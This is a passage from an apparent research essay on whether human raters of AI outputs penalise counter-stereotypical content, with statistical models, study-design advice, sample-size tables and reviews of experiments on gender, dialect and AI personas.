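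For a woman in a male-typed role, the effect plausibly ranges from 0.1 in her favour to 0.2 against her, and is most likely a penalty slightly above zero. If the same range applied to the two engineer stories, 47 to 55 raters in 100 would choose the one about the man. For a man in a female-typed role, the evidence supports a penalty of about 0.1 to 0.3, so 52 to 57 raters in 100 would choose a story about a female nurse over the same story about a male nurse. These ranges are judgements about typical roles, and particular occupations can fall outside them. In the American audits, for example, male nurses received fewer than half as many callbacks as equally qualified women.

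## What would count as a lack-of-fit penalty in ratings of model outputs?

An AI model's response may conflict with a rater's stereotypes through a character in the text, the assistant's persona, the dialect of the text, or the fact that a machine is doing this kind of work at all. Lack-of-fit theory predicts something different for each of these mismatches, and some of them can hardly affect a comparison of two responses.

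The Bradley-Terry model shows why. Let δ, the fit penalty, be the amount of score (in log-odds) that an output loses for being counter-stereotypical when its quality is the same. If q is an output's quality, and m is 1 for a counter-stereotypical output and 0 for any other, the gap between two outputs is

$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) - \delta\,(m_A - m_B)$$

When both outputs go against the stereotype, the last term is zero because the penalty cancels. Raters' choices between the two won't show a penalty, even if the raters dislike both.

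| What fails to fit | Descriptive pathway (low expectations) | Prescriptive pathway (disapproval) | Does the penalty cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person depicted, such as a female engineer | Her skill is less convincing, so the story seems weaker | Raters dislike her for being forceful or successful | Only if both outputs depict a woman |
| Assistant's persona, such as a female voice giving advice on car repair | The advice seems less expert | Raters dislike the voice for being blunt | Usually, because both outputs have the same persona |
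| Dialect or style | The text seems less knowledgeable | Raters think the dialect improper in a serious answer | Not if only one output uses it |
| AI as a worker, such as a chatbot comforting a widow | The response seems shallow | Raters object to a machine that claims to care | Almost always, because AI wrote both outputs |

A prompt for a story about an engineer doesn't specify the engineer's gender, so the two outputs can differ in gender and the ratings can show a penalty. The penalty is probably smaller than in ratings of real people, because a rater can find a character cold or implausible and still enjoy the story. Even when the engineers have the same gender, the penalty cancels out less completely than the formula suggests. If both are women but only one gives orders, disapproval of forceful women counts against only one story.

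Many users may perceive no gender in a model's persona, and so have none to penalise. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, a survey from 2026, 46.6% of regular users saw the models as ungendered, 25.1% as more male and 15.7% as more female. An experiment that assigns a gender to a persona therefore has to check that participants notice it. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes one such check, in which participants chatted for three minutes with a model instructed to perform a gender chosen at random from a seven-point scale, then rated the model's gender on the same scale.

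Voices make gender more obvious but also differ in other ways. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) used one procedure to make introverted and extroverted versions of female and male voices. The 388 participants could tell the two versions apart only when the voice was female, and the introverted male voice had a noticeable Southern American accent. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) warns designers that a choice between agents that differ only in voice could become "a referendum on gender". An experiment on fit needs that kind of choice, which is hard to set up.

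It is also hard to tell whether a preference for standard English is a lack-of-fit penalty. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang answered hard questions about short videos. Each participant got suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard American English and one using the participant's own variety. Both groups relied more on the assistant that used standard English. The speakers of African American English also preferred and trusted it more, while the speakers of Queer slang showed no significant preference. Perhaps participants thought that standard English sounded more knowledgeable, which would be a lack of fit between the dialect's speakers and the task. But they may have resented a machine for imitating their community, which would be a mismatch between the dialect and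 the AI. Telling some raters that a person wrote the text would help to separate these explanations.

### Building a fair comparison

The simplest matched pair is two versions of a text that differ only in names and pronouns. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, prepared six profiles of employees at an AI start-up and a gender-swapped version of each, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes. They showed 198 participants either the original or the swapped set, and found no significant overall difference in how likeable participants found the employees. This comparison is a weak test of bias because each set had a balance of men and women, so a preference for women across all profiles would have raised both averages equally.

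Raters who see both versions of one text side by side will soon guess what the study is about, and some will try to look fair. Using two different stories avoids this. Suppose stories A and B are both about an engineer, and each exists in a male and a female version. Half the raters compare A with a man against B with a woman, and the other half compare A with a woman against B with a man. The log-odds of choosing the man's story in the two halves are

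$$(q_A - q_B) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad (q_B - q_A) + \delta$$

and their average is δ, whichever story is better. If A is ahead by 0.40 and δ is 0.20, about 65% of raters in one half and 45% in the other choose the man's story. The log-odds are 0.60 and −0.20, which average 0.20. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, swapped names in this way to test how 22 language models chose between CVs.

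Half the raters in each group should also see the man's story first, in case the order affects their choice. Lambert describes a subtler problem, prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much. The engineer's gender should therefore become clear at about the same point in both stories.

If a model writes the male and female versions of a story freely, it may write one of them better. Separate raters can check this by comparing the stories with the group cue removed. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced gendered terms with neutral ones before asking people to compare the tone of two messages or call them the same. The same method works for quality. If raters split evenly on the neutral stories but favour the man's story when they know the gender, the cue is probably responsible.

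Researchers cannot neatly remove dialect from a text, and how they build the pairs of texts they compare can determine the result. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts in African American and mainstream English. When software had converted mainstream texts into African American English, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher. When people had rewritten African American English texts in mainstream English, only six models did. The tests differed in other ways, but the translated text more often scored lower in both. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a penalty for awkward translation.

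Even in a well-matched comparison, raters may favour men's stories because of a general preference unrelated to fit. If that preference is g and the lack-of-fit penalty is δ, raters should favour the man's story by g + δ in male-typed roles, g in neutral roles and g − δ in female-typed roles. Half the difference between male-typed and female-typed roles is then δ. In the hiring audits, men in female-typed roles faced a larger penalty than women in male-typed ones. If the same is true of ratings, this calculation gives the average of the two penalties, and a study needs neutral roles to estimate each one separately. Bias also varied between similar occupations in the audits, so a study needs several roles of each type.

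Gender must be irrelevant to the request as well. If a user asks for a realistic story about a typical engineer in 1950, a male engineer is arguably the better answer. A female engineer may also make a text slightly less predictable, and raters may prefer familiar text. A control story could include an equally unexpected detail unrelated to any social group, such as an engineer who keeps bees. If raters mark that story down just as much, stereotypes are not needed to explain the penalty.

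### Why clear criteria should shrink the penalty

Low expectations affect ratings mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, so they have little influence on a rater who only checks whether a story is under 500 words. Clear criteria should do less to reduce disapproval, because disapproval doesn't come from misreading the evidence.

However, raters don't always judge each criterion separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that when responses did not belong to the prompt, annotators marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as for irrelevance, although only relevance depends on the prompt. Precise instructions, several examples and training could partly fix this. Without them, a rater who dislikes the engineer might also score the plot lower.

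A badly chosen criterion could even enlarge the penalty. If raters are asked to score realism, those who know that most engineers are men may count a female engineer as a flaw. Raters may also interpret vague criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who always applies the same private definition will look consistent, so asking the same question twice won't expose the problem, but interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria might.

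### Why scores and choices can disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected people's scores and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses. The two methods gave different verdicts for 58% of the pairs. Both methods allowed ties, so some of these differences were between a tie and a preference. Even so, 58% is not far below the 67% expected if the three possible verdicts were equally common and the methods were independent. Differences were more likely when the responses were close in quality, as the two engineer stories are.

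It isn't clear whether the lack-of-fit penalty should be larger when raters choose between two outputs or when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges and added an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, to the response a judge had rejected. The judges switched to that response in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two, but in only 9% when they scored each one. When the responses were equally good, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Human raters may behave differently, but if they have to choose between two equally good stories about an engineer, the engineer's gender may be the most visible difference.

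An experiment with people suggests the opposite. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012), 554 participants acted as employers and chose someone to do a maths or word-search task. Employers earned money based on how well that person did in a second round, and could take a random person instead. They knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, which was 9 or 10. On the maths task, when employers saw only one candidate, 65% accepted a man with a score of 9 but only 44% accepted a woman with a score of 10. When they saw these two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man.

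Bohnet and colleagues never showed employers a man and a woman with equal scores together. Comparing candidates helped because it drew attention to a difference in performance, and two equally good stories have no such difference. The evidence that comparison weakened the stereotype is also less secure than the evidence that it made employers give scores more weight, because only the second effect remained significant when the analysis included both. Comparison can also encourage stereotyping. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators treated a candidate more favourably when the candidate's gender was the stronger one in the pool, even though their own chance of being good was the same.

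Direct comparison plausibly reduces the penalty when one output is clearly better and increases it when the two are equal. Part of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula alone, in which a δ of 0.20 moves an even split to 55% but an 88% preference only to 90%. Shifting standards could also hide a penalty in the scores. The best design collects scores and choices from different raters, so that neither influences the other.

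People agree more on choices than on scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them, and they agreed more when comparing on nearly every criterion. The gain was largest for overall quality, one of the vaguest criteria. Better agreement makes a small effect easier to detect, but experts can also agree because they share a bias.

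Bohnet and colleagues also ran a small control that suggests how to separate the two pathways. They told some employers a candidate's actual second-round score, so those employers had nothing to predict. On the maths task, 35% then accepted the man and 41% accepted the woman, so the earlier preference for men probably came from low expectations of women rather than dislike. A study of stories could similarly vary how clearly the plot proves the engineer's ability, since clear proof should remove low expectations but not disapproval.

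### How many judgements a study needs

The hiring evidence suggested that 47 to 55 raters in 100 would choose the story about the male engineer. Distinguishing such small preferences from an even split takes a large study. For a true preference p, the number of independent judgements required is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a preference that really exists.

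| True preference for the stereotypical output | Fit penalty δ | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 57% | 0.28 | 400 |

By this standard, Basoah and colleagues had enough speakers of Queer slang to reliably detect a preference only if at least about 56% of them shared it. They found no significant preference, but that doesn't rule out a small penalty.

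If half the judgements are ties and the researchers exclude them, they need about 1,560 judgements to get 780 usable choices. Comparing male-typed roles with neutral ones, to remove a general preference for men, also requires more judgements. Detecting a δ of 0.20 this way takes about 3,100 in total, because the estimated preference is uncertain for both types of role.

The largest increase in the required number of judgements may come from raters usually judging many pairs each, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. If each rater judges k pairs and the correlation between any two of a rater's answers is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, a study that would need 780 independent judgements needs about 1,520.

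Raters who work together may resemble each other too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. No one has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the example shows only how much it could matter.

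### What else could hide or imitate the penalty

Careless or arbitrary answers pull every result towards an even split. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If 40% of raters choose between the engineer stories at random and 55% of the others prefer the man's, only 53% of all raters will choose the man's. The study then needs about 2,200 judgements instead of 780.

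Repeating some pairs later, in reverse order, or with reworded instructions would show how consistent the raters are. Removing inconsistent raters could bias the results, because they may also differ from the rest in other ways. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful. Researchers should therefore set their rules for excluding raters before they see the results.

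Opposite biases can also cancel out. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) found no overall bias for some professions in a simulated hiring task because male and female decision-makers leaned in opposite directions. An average across both groups would hide these biases, and a reward model trained on an equal mix of their ratings would not learn them. If a company's raters were mostly men or mostly women, the biases would no longer cancel out.

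Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could also shift what raters prefer. In their model, if a fifth of judgements come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Lambert lists a related open question, whether repeatedly labelling the same kind of data changes a person's preferences.

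In an experiment, random assignment prevents fatigue from creating a false fit penalty, because tired and rested raters are equally likely to see each version. In ordinary preference data, stories about women might reach raters at a different time or in a different batch, so an effect of fatigue could look like a fit penalty. Fatigue could also change the size of a real penalty. A rater hurrying through the two-hundredth pair of the day may rely on stereotypes more than a volunteer who sees ten, so a study of volunteers could underestimate the penalty in commercial data unless it also tests people at the end of a long session.

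## Do people rate equally good AI outputs lower when they defy expectations?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people compare AI-written texts of equal quality that differ only in whether a character fits a stereotype, but materials and methods for one exist. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) audits reward models using pairs of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in their gendered words, but the pairs have no human preference labels. In *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating each crowd worker's bias with questions in which only the social group changes. Developers could then account for these estimates when turning the workers' answers into a dataset.

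The existing evidence is less direct. The closest comes from people who write stories with an AI and can accept or reject the characters it suggests. Ratings of AI-written replies to sexist remarks are less relevant because the replies aren't compared with stereotypical text. In experiments with gendered assistants, participants usually rate the assistant rather than its answers. Comparisons between AI and human authors are the least relevant, because most of any penalty they reveal would apply equally to both outputs when an AI wrote both.

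### Characters in stories

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to write short stories on their phones by continuing seven openings, including one about a new president's first hundred days. For 340 of the participants, predictive text offered up to three possible next words. These came from a language model, which the researchers had told to steer each story towards a particular kind of character, so the suggestions might favour a male president for one participant and a female president for another. The other 74 participants wrote without suggestions.

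The table shows how many characters participants wrote with the stereotypical gender for each one they wrote with the other gender. In the two wedding stories, the stereotypical choice is a partner of the opposite sex.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
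| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference, presumably because most participants were already writing stereotypical characters. Counter-stereotypical suggestions brought the ratios much closer to even, but the stereotypical character remained more common in every story. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested male and female detectives equally often, only about a quarter of the resulting stories would have a female detective.

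Participants were also less likely to accept a word if it would make the character a woman. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations for the detective and 0.44 for the president. This doesn't seem to be because the keyboard that favoured women gave worse suggestions in general. In the president story, participants used words from the two keyboards about equally often, and their use differed only for the words that settled the president's gender.

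These effects are large. For a yes-or-no choice, they imply a log-odds gap of about 0.9 or more, over four times the largest plausible penalty for a woman in a male-typed role, based on the hiring evidence. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat about 840 suggested words as independent when they came from roughly 335 stories. But the results would probably remain significant even if the words within each story were perfectly correlated.

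Raters are unlikely to show a gap this large. A writer often has a character in mind before the keyboard suggests a word, and can't use a word that conflicts with that character, however good it is. A rater reads a finished story and has no such plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the expectation that the lack-of-fit model starts from, but it doesn't test whether people judge a story to be worse when it breaks that expectation.

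The detective story gives some evidence for the descriptive pathway over backlash. Its opening described Detective John Wilson's partner as either trustworthy or untrustworthy, without giving the partner's gender. People think that women should be warm, so backlash ought to make writers especially reluctant to accept a woman as the untrustworthy partner. But they accepted suggestions of a woman about equally often in both versions (the difference of 0.12 standard deviations was not significant). They accepted suggestions of a man more often when the partner was untrustworthy, by 0.57 standard deviations. Writers seem to have followed their beliefs about what men and women are like. This is only a mild test of backlash, because crime fiction has many untrustworthy women and readers may enjoy them.

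Baumler and Daumé also could not entirely rule out that participants rejected words for being less predictable, regardless of what the words implied about gender. They think predictability can't explain the whole result, since participants often settled a character's gender early in the story.

Evidence from ratings of finished fiction is less consistent. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) analysed 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, an amateur fiction site. They extracted the verbs and adjectives used with male and female characters, and had crowd workers sort the common ones into categories such as "strong", "dependent" and "domestic". They then tested which categories predicted that a story's rating would be above the median.

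Stories with strong women or domestic men tended to get low ratings, which is consistent with a lack-of-fit penalty. But so did stories with weak or dependent women, who fit the stereotype. Stories with sexual and violent men, who also fit a stereotype, tended to get high ratings. The analysis could not control for the quality of the writing or the kinds of story in which these characters tend to appear, so readers may have been responding to either. People wrote all the stories, so the results concern readers' tastes in fiction, not their reactions to AI.

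*Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, a 2023 study of fairy tales, includes a very small test whose result is evidence against a penalty. A model wrote stories from passages in their original form and from the same passages with the genders swapped. An annotator gave the stories from swapped passages an average of 5.67 out of 6, compared with 4.93 for the others. With a single annotator and 30 pairs of stories, the difference may reflect one person's taste, or the model may have happened to write better stories from the swapped passages.

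*User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that people preferred stereotypical career advice, but for reasons that may have little to do with how well it fit them. The researchers built two systems that suggested college majors based on a person's Facebook likes. One relied on the choices of people of the same gender. For the other, the researchers represented each user as a list of numbers and removed the component that separated the average woman from the average man. This second system was no less accurate on existing data. Yet in a study of more than 200 students, acceptance averaged 0.279 for its recommendations and 0.372 for those of the gendered system. Students' acceptance of a career was also significantly correlated with how gender-skewed they thought it was.

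However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers also tried to reduce the influence of popularity by removing the terms that favoured common majors, but only from the debiased system. Students may have rejected its suggestions because they were more obscure. They were also judging advice about their own lives, and a woman who rejects a suggestion to study engineering may simply not want to be an engineer, though she might still enjoy a story about one. Baumler and Daumé cite a similar study in which women had a stronger preference for gender-biased recommendations, which could reflect their own interests as easily as prejudice against women.

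### Replies to sexist remarks

Some AI outputs state that a stereotype is wrong, which goes further than depicting an unusual character. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write one-sentence replies to 20 negative claims about women or men, such as "Women are bad at science" and "Men lack empathy for others". The replies used several strategies, including facts, humour and warnings about the harm stereotypes do. Seventy-five Americans, about half of them women, then rated 185 of the replies, and an average of 12 people judged each one.

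On average, 35.8% of the people who saw a reply called it potentially offensive, and 16.7% called it implausible. A majority of raters found 35 of the replies offensive but only six implausible. Raters who found a reply implausible were somewhat more likely to find it offensive, but the correlation was only 0.32, so the two judgments were largely separate.

The 35.8% doesn't show that raters penalised replies for defying a stereotype, because there is no baseline to compare it with. Nobody rated replies that agreed with the sexist claims, which would presumably have offended more people. The replies that raters objected to also suggest other explanations. Most raters found it offensive when ChatGPT praised women as capable leaders who could handle their emotions "without shedding a tear". None objected when it praised them as capable decision-makers with both emotional intelligence and logical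 reasoning. Both replies defy the stereotype by presenting women as competent, so competence was probably not the problem. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that the reply about tears offended people by implying that showing emotion is a weakness.

Humour caused the most offence. In one reply, the writer jokes that her husband can't have dominance in his DNA because he can't fold a fitted sheet. A rater who doesn't believe men should be dominant could still dislike the joke because it mocks the husband or isn't funny.

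Differences between ratings of ChatGPT's replies about women and men are limited evidence for the lack-of-fit model, because the replies were not equally good. Raters thought that facts were considerably better at countering stereotypes about women than about men, by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Female raters in particular often found the facts about men offensive or implausible. This resembles the hiring audits, in which men in female-typed jobs faced the larger penalty. But to rebut the claim that men don't care for others, ChatGPT said that men were more likely than women to give to charity and volunteer. To rebut the claim that women are irrational, it said that men and women make decisions in similar ways. The claim about men is surprising and presents women as less generous, so raters had reasons to reject it that were unrelated to how men should behave.

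Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 1,247 Americans in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*. They chose five claims about women whose replies earlier raters had found plausible and inoffensive. Some participants read replies that gave facts against the stereotype, and others read replies pointing out that anyone can have the trait. Average enjoyment on a 0–100 scale was 64 for the first kind and 66 for the second. Readers seem to like such text reasonably well when it has no obvious faults, but these figures lack a baseline too, because participants in the other groups did not rate their enjoyment.

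Participants who agreed more with openly sexist statements enjoyed the replies less, with a correlation of −0.25. Enjoyment had almost no relation to their scores on the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate women with family and men with careers. This pattern is consistent with raters penalising text that conflicted with their beliefs, but simple disagreement explains it just as well. Someone who believes that women drive badly will probably not enjoy being told otherwise. A story with a female racing driver would be a better test, because it departs from the stereotype without including an argument against it.

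Kiritchenko and colleagues also tried to measure how much people disliked the replies by asking for the lowest payment they would accept to read ten more exchanges. A computer drew a random amount up to $2, and anyone who had asked for that much or less read the exchanges and received the amount drawn, so participants had no reason to exaggerate. They asked for more to read replies that challenged stereotypes than to read neutral or stereotypical exchanges. But in a pilot study they were more willing to read the broader replies than the stereotypical exchanges, and in the main study the amounts were unrelated to how much people said they enjoyed the text. The researchers suspect that the procedure confused participants and treat the result as inconclusive.

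Reading the replies did not significantly change implicit bias overall. Bias was lower among older participants who had read the facts but higher among younger women. With so many subgroups, some of these differences may be due to chance. Participants also read only five short replies, far fewer than a rater would read over months of work, so the experiment doesn't show whether labelling a large amount of counter-stereotypical text would change a rater's preferences.

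Both this experiment and the one on predictive text suggest that raters' beliefs matter more than their gender. In Baumler and Daumé's study, participants' gender did not significantly affect which gendered suggestions they accepted, but their beliefs made a difference in at least one story. Among participants who saw a clear difference in competence between men and women, those who rated women higher wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them. (To encourage honesty, the researchers asked participants how their ten closest friends saw each group.) If the same is true of people who rate AI outputs, hiring roughly equal numbers of men and women, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would not be enough to balance their expectations.

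### Gendered assistants and robots

An assistant with a female voice may get lower ratings on car repair because listeners doubt that women know about cars, or because they dislike that voice whatever the topic. As with the engineer stories, an experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it varies the task as well as the voice's gender.

Much of the research close to this design concerns robots. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) reviews several examples. Tay and colleagues found that 198 people in Singapore were more comfortable with the idea of masculine-looking robots doing security work and feminine-looking robots doing household cleaning. Lack of fit predicts this pattern, but comfort is not a judgement of how well the robot works. Law and colleagues found that a robot can seem more competent when its gender matches the task, which is better evidence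 for the descriptive pathway. Bryant and colleagues caution that a match does not necessarily make people trust a robot more.

Galatolo and colleagues studied what a robot says as well as how it looks, which makes their study closer to one of how people rate an AI's answers. In their experiment with 400 participants, humanoid robots discussed either the shortage of women in science and engineering or the low number of men who take parental leave. Participants generally found the male robots more credible, particularly on stereotypes about men, and found the female robots less credible when they challenged stereotypes about women. This pattern was strongest among male participants.

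Low expectations of female speakers would explain the result better than listeners' suspicion that a female robot is taking its own side. That suspicion can't be the whole explanation, since the male robots were especially credible when they spoke about men. But both topics concerned gender equality, so the experiment doesn't show whether a female robot would also be less credible on unrelated topics such as bridge design.

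Many people associate management with men, but experiments on AI managers have produced mixed results. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) concludes that people apply their gender biases about human managers to AI managers too. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated managers with feminine faces as more competent and trustworthy than those with masculine faces. The manager's face accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the advantage appeared mainly when participants received a favourable outcome and the manager seemed highly competent.

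The result is closer to Heilman's boomerang effect, the extra credit that a woman can get for clear success at a male-typed task. A simple lack-of-fit penalty should have led raters to rate the feminine managers lower. Alternatively, raters might simply like feminine faces in general, which a comparison with a female-typed role could have revealed.

Other experiments found no significant effect of gender alone. Reina and colleagues showed nine computer-generated faces to 359 men, women and non-binary people, who rated them on qualities such as likeability, agency and warmth. Ratings did not differ significantly between masculine, feminine and neutral faces, though participants' sexist attitudes did affect how they judged some of the faces. The experiment did not test fit with a role, because the faces were not given jobs, but it does suggest that a face alone is a weak cue. Reina and colleagues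 also cite an experiment in which changing the gender of a small robot's voice had no significant effect on users' attitudes, possibly because the robot did not look human enough to prompt gender-based expectations.

An assistant's task can also change which gender people think it has. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, played 343 participants a male, female or ambiguous voice talking about a male-typed, female-typed or neutral topic. Participants who saw the topic as more masculine also tended to hear the voice as more masculine. Earlier research they cite found that even clearly female voices seem less feminine when discussing products associated with men. Listeners may therefore perceive a smaller mismatch between voice and task than researchers intended, and some experiments may find no penalty because participants barely noticed the mismatch.

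The closest evidence on dialect is still the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, whose results are consistent with a penalty for African American English even among people who speak it. The experiment did not test whether people are more likely to label the dialect rude or offensive, which would be closer to the prescriptive pathway. Such a tendency would matter for RLHF because the InstructGPT contractors judged outputs for harm as well as helpfulness.

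People also treat AI agents differently depending on their assigned gender, in ways that have no obvious connection to the quality of the agents' work. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) examined whether people cooperated with AI partners in a game. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* reports that people in that study were more likely to exploit female-labelled AI agents than their human counterparts. Exploiting a partner is very different from judging its answer to be poor, and the partner had no male-typed or female-typed job for its gender to conflict with.

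### When the author is an AI

People may also think that some work doesn't suit a machine. In the meta-analysis *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer (2026) reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. One possible reason is lack of fit, where people believe that a machine lacks the warmth or judgement a job needs. If so, they should penalise a chatbot more when it comforts a widow than when it changes her flight, whereas a general dislike of dealing with machines should lead to about the same penalty for both.

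Suppose an experiment shows everyone the same letter of condolence but tells half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If the second group rates it lower, the label must be the cause. But even a large labelling effect would have almost no influence on RLHF, where raters normally compare two AI outputs.

To see why, let *a* be the amount of score that a text loses because an AI wrote it. Let *h* be how human-like its style is, and *c* the amount it loses for each unit of human-likeness, because raters find that style unsuitable for a machine. An output of quality *q* then gets a score of *q* − *a* − *ch*, and the gap between two AI outputs is

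$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) - c\,(h_A - h_B)$$

The penalty for AI authorship, *a*, cancels, just as a fit penalty does when both outputs defy the stereotype. The penalty for human-like style remains whenever one output is more human-like than the other. Suppose two replies to the widow are equally good, but in the first the AI says it shares her grief, and in the second it offers sympathy without claiming any feelings. If the replies differ by one unit of *h* and *c* is 0.20, about 45% of raters will choose the first. A reward model could learn this preference from their choices, and training would then make the policy's style less human-like.

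The penalty for AI authorship would also remain if raters compared an AI's text with a person's and could tell which was which, but better writing can outweigh it. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people each compared five pairs of health articles, one by a language model and one by a person. They thought the model's article was better at including the necessary information in 62% of the comparisons, and the human one in 30%. Leaving out ties, this is a log-odds gap of about 0.73 in the model's favour. Any penalty for AI authorship was therefore smaller than the advantage readers saw in the model's writing. Many people may think that explaining health information suits an AI, though, so the result may not apply to letters of condolence.

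Human-like style may not carry a penalty. According to *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, an article from LMU Munich, human-like features can encourage people to cooperate with an AI but also risk importing gender biases from human relationships. If raters like such features, *c* is negative and training would make the policy more human-like. The sign could also depend on the task, since people may welcome friendly small talk from a tutor but find it irritating from a program that fixes code.

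Raters may also prefer less human-like replies for reasons other than lack of fit. If an AI tells a widow that it lost its own husband, a rater instructed to value truthfulness should mark the reply down because it is false. A fair test would compare replies that make no false claims and differ only in warmth or informality, on both emotional and practical tasks. If raters penalised the warmer style only on emotional tasks, they would probably be reacting to a machine in a role that they think requires feelings. A similar penalty on both kinds of task would suggest that they prefer a plainer style.

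## Could the cause be a taste for familiar text?

A story about a female engineer goes against a stereotype, but it is also slightly less expected than one about a man. If raters prefer text that meets their expectations, they could mark the story down without thinking any less of women. They would also mark down an odd plot or an unusual metaphor, and teaching them about gender bias would not help. This explanation is hard to rule out because a stereotype is an expectation, so nearly all counter-stereotypical text is less predictable.

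### Why people might prefer what they expect

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes something in. According to *Make It Short and Easy* (2017), people tend to like and believe information more when it is easy to process. Repetition is one thing that makes it easier. In *When twice is better than once* (2021), people liked items more after seeing them again, which is known as the mere-exposure effect, provided that other items came in between. A rater who has read many stories about male engineers may find the next one easy to read and mistake that ease for good writing.

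Familiar material can also become dull. *Headlines win elections* (2023) notes that for some kinds of material the mere-exposure effect reverses, especially after 30 or more presentations. Three experiments in *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989) fit the theory that people prefer products that differ moderately from their category to those that match it or differ completely. A female engineer is at most a moderate surprise, so by this theory she might make a story more appealing. But de Hooge and Fischer, in *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?*, call the evidence for the theory circumstantial.

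### Reading about a man in a woman's job

People read less predictable words more slowly, so researchers can observe unexpectedness directly in reading times. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) linked reading times across five language families to surprisal, a measure of predictability defined as the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context.

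Pronouns that clash with a job can have this effect. Reali, Esaulova and colleagues (2015), in *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading*, tracked the eyes of 31 British students as they read about people identified only by initials. Each description indicated a job, such as installing power lines or selling flowers, and the next sentence called the person "he" or "she". Redl, Eerland and Sanders (2018), in *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn 'his' across stereotype contexts*, had 82 Dutch participants read about groups doing things such as yoga or football tricks, followed by a man's or a woman's name. The table gives the average reading time, in milliseconds, for the words just after the pronoun (in English) or for the name (in Dutch).

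| Study | Job or activity | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reali and colleagues | Female-typed | 427 | 380 |
| Reali and colleagues | Male-typed | 363 | 355 |
| Redl and colleagues | Female-typed | 456 | 419 |
| Redl and colleagues | Male-typed | 422 | 427 |

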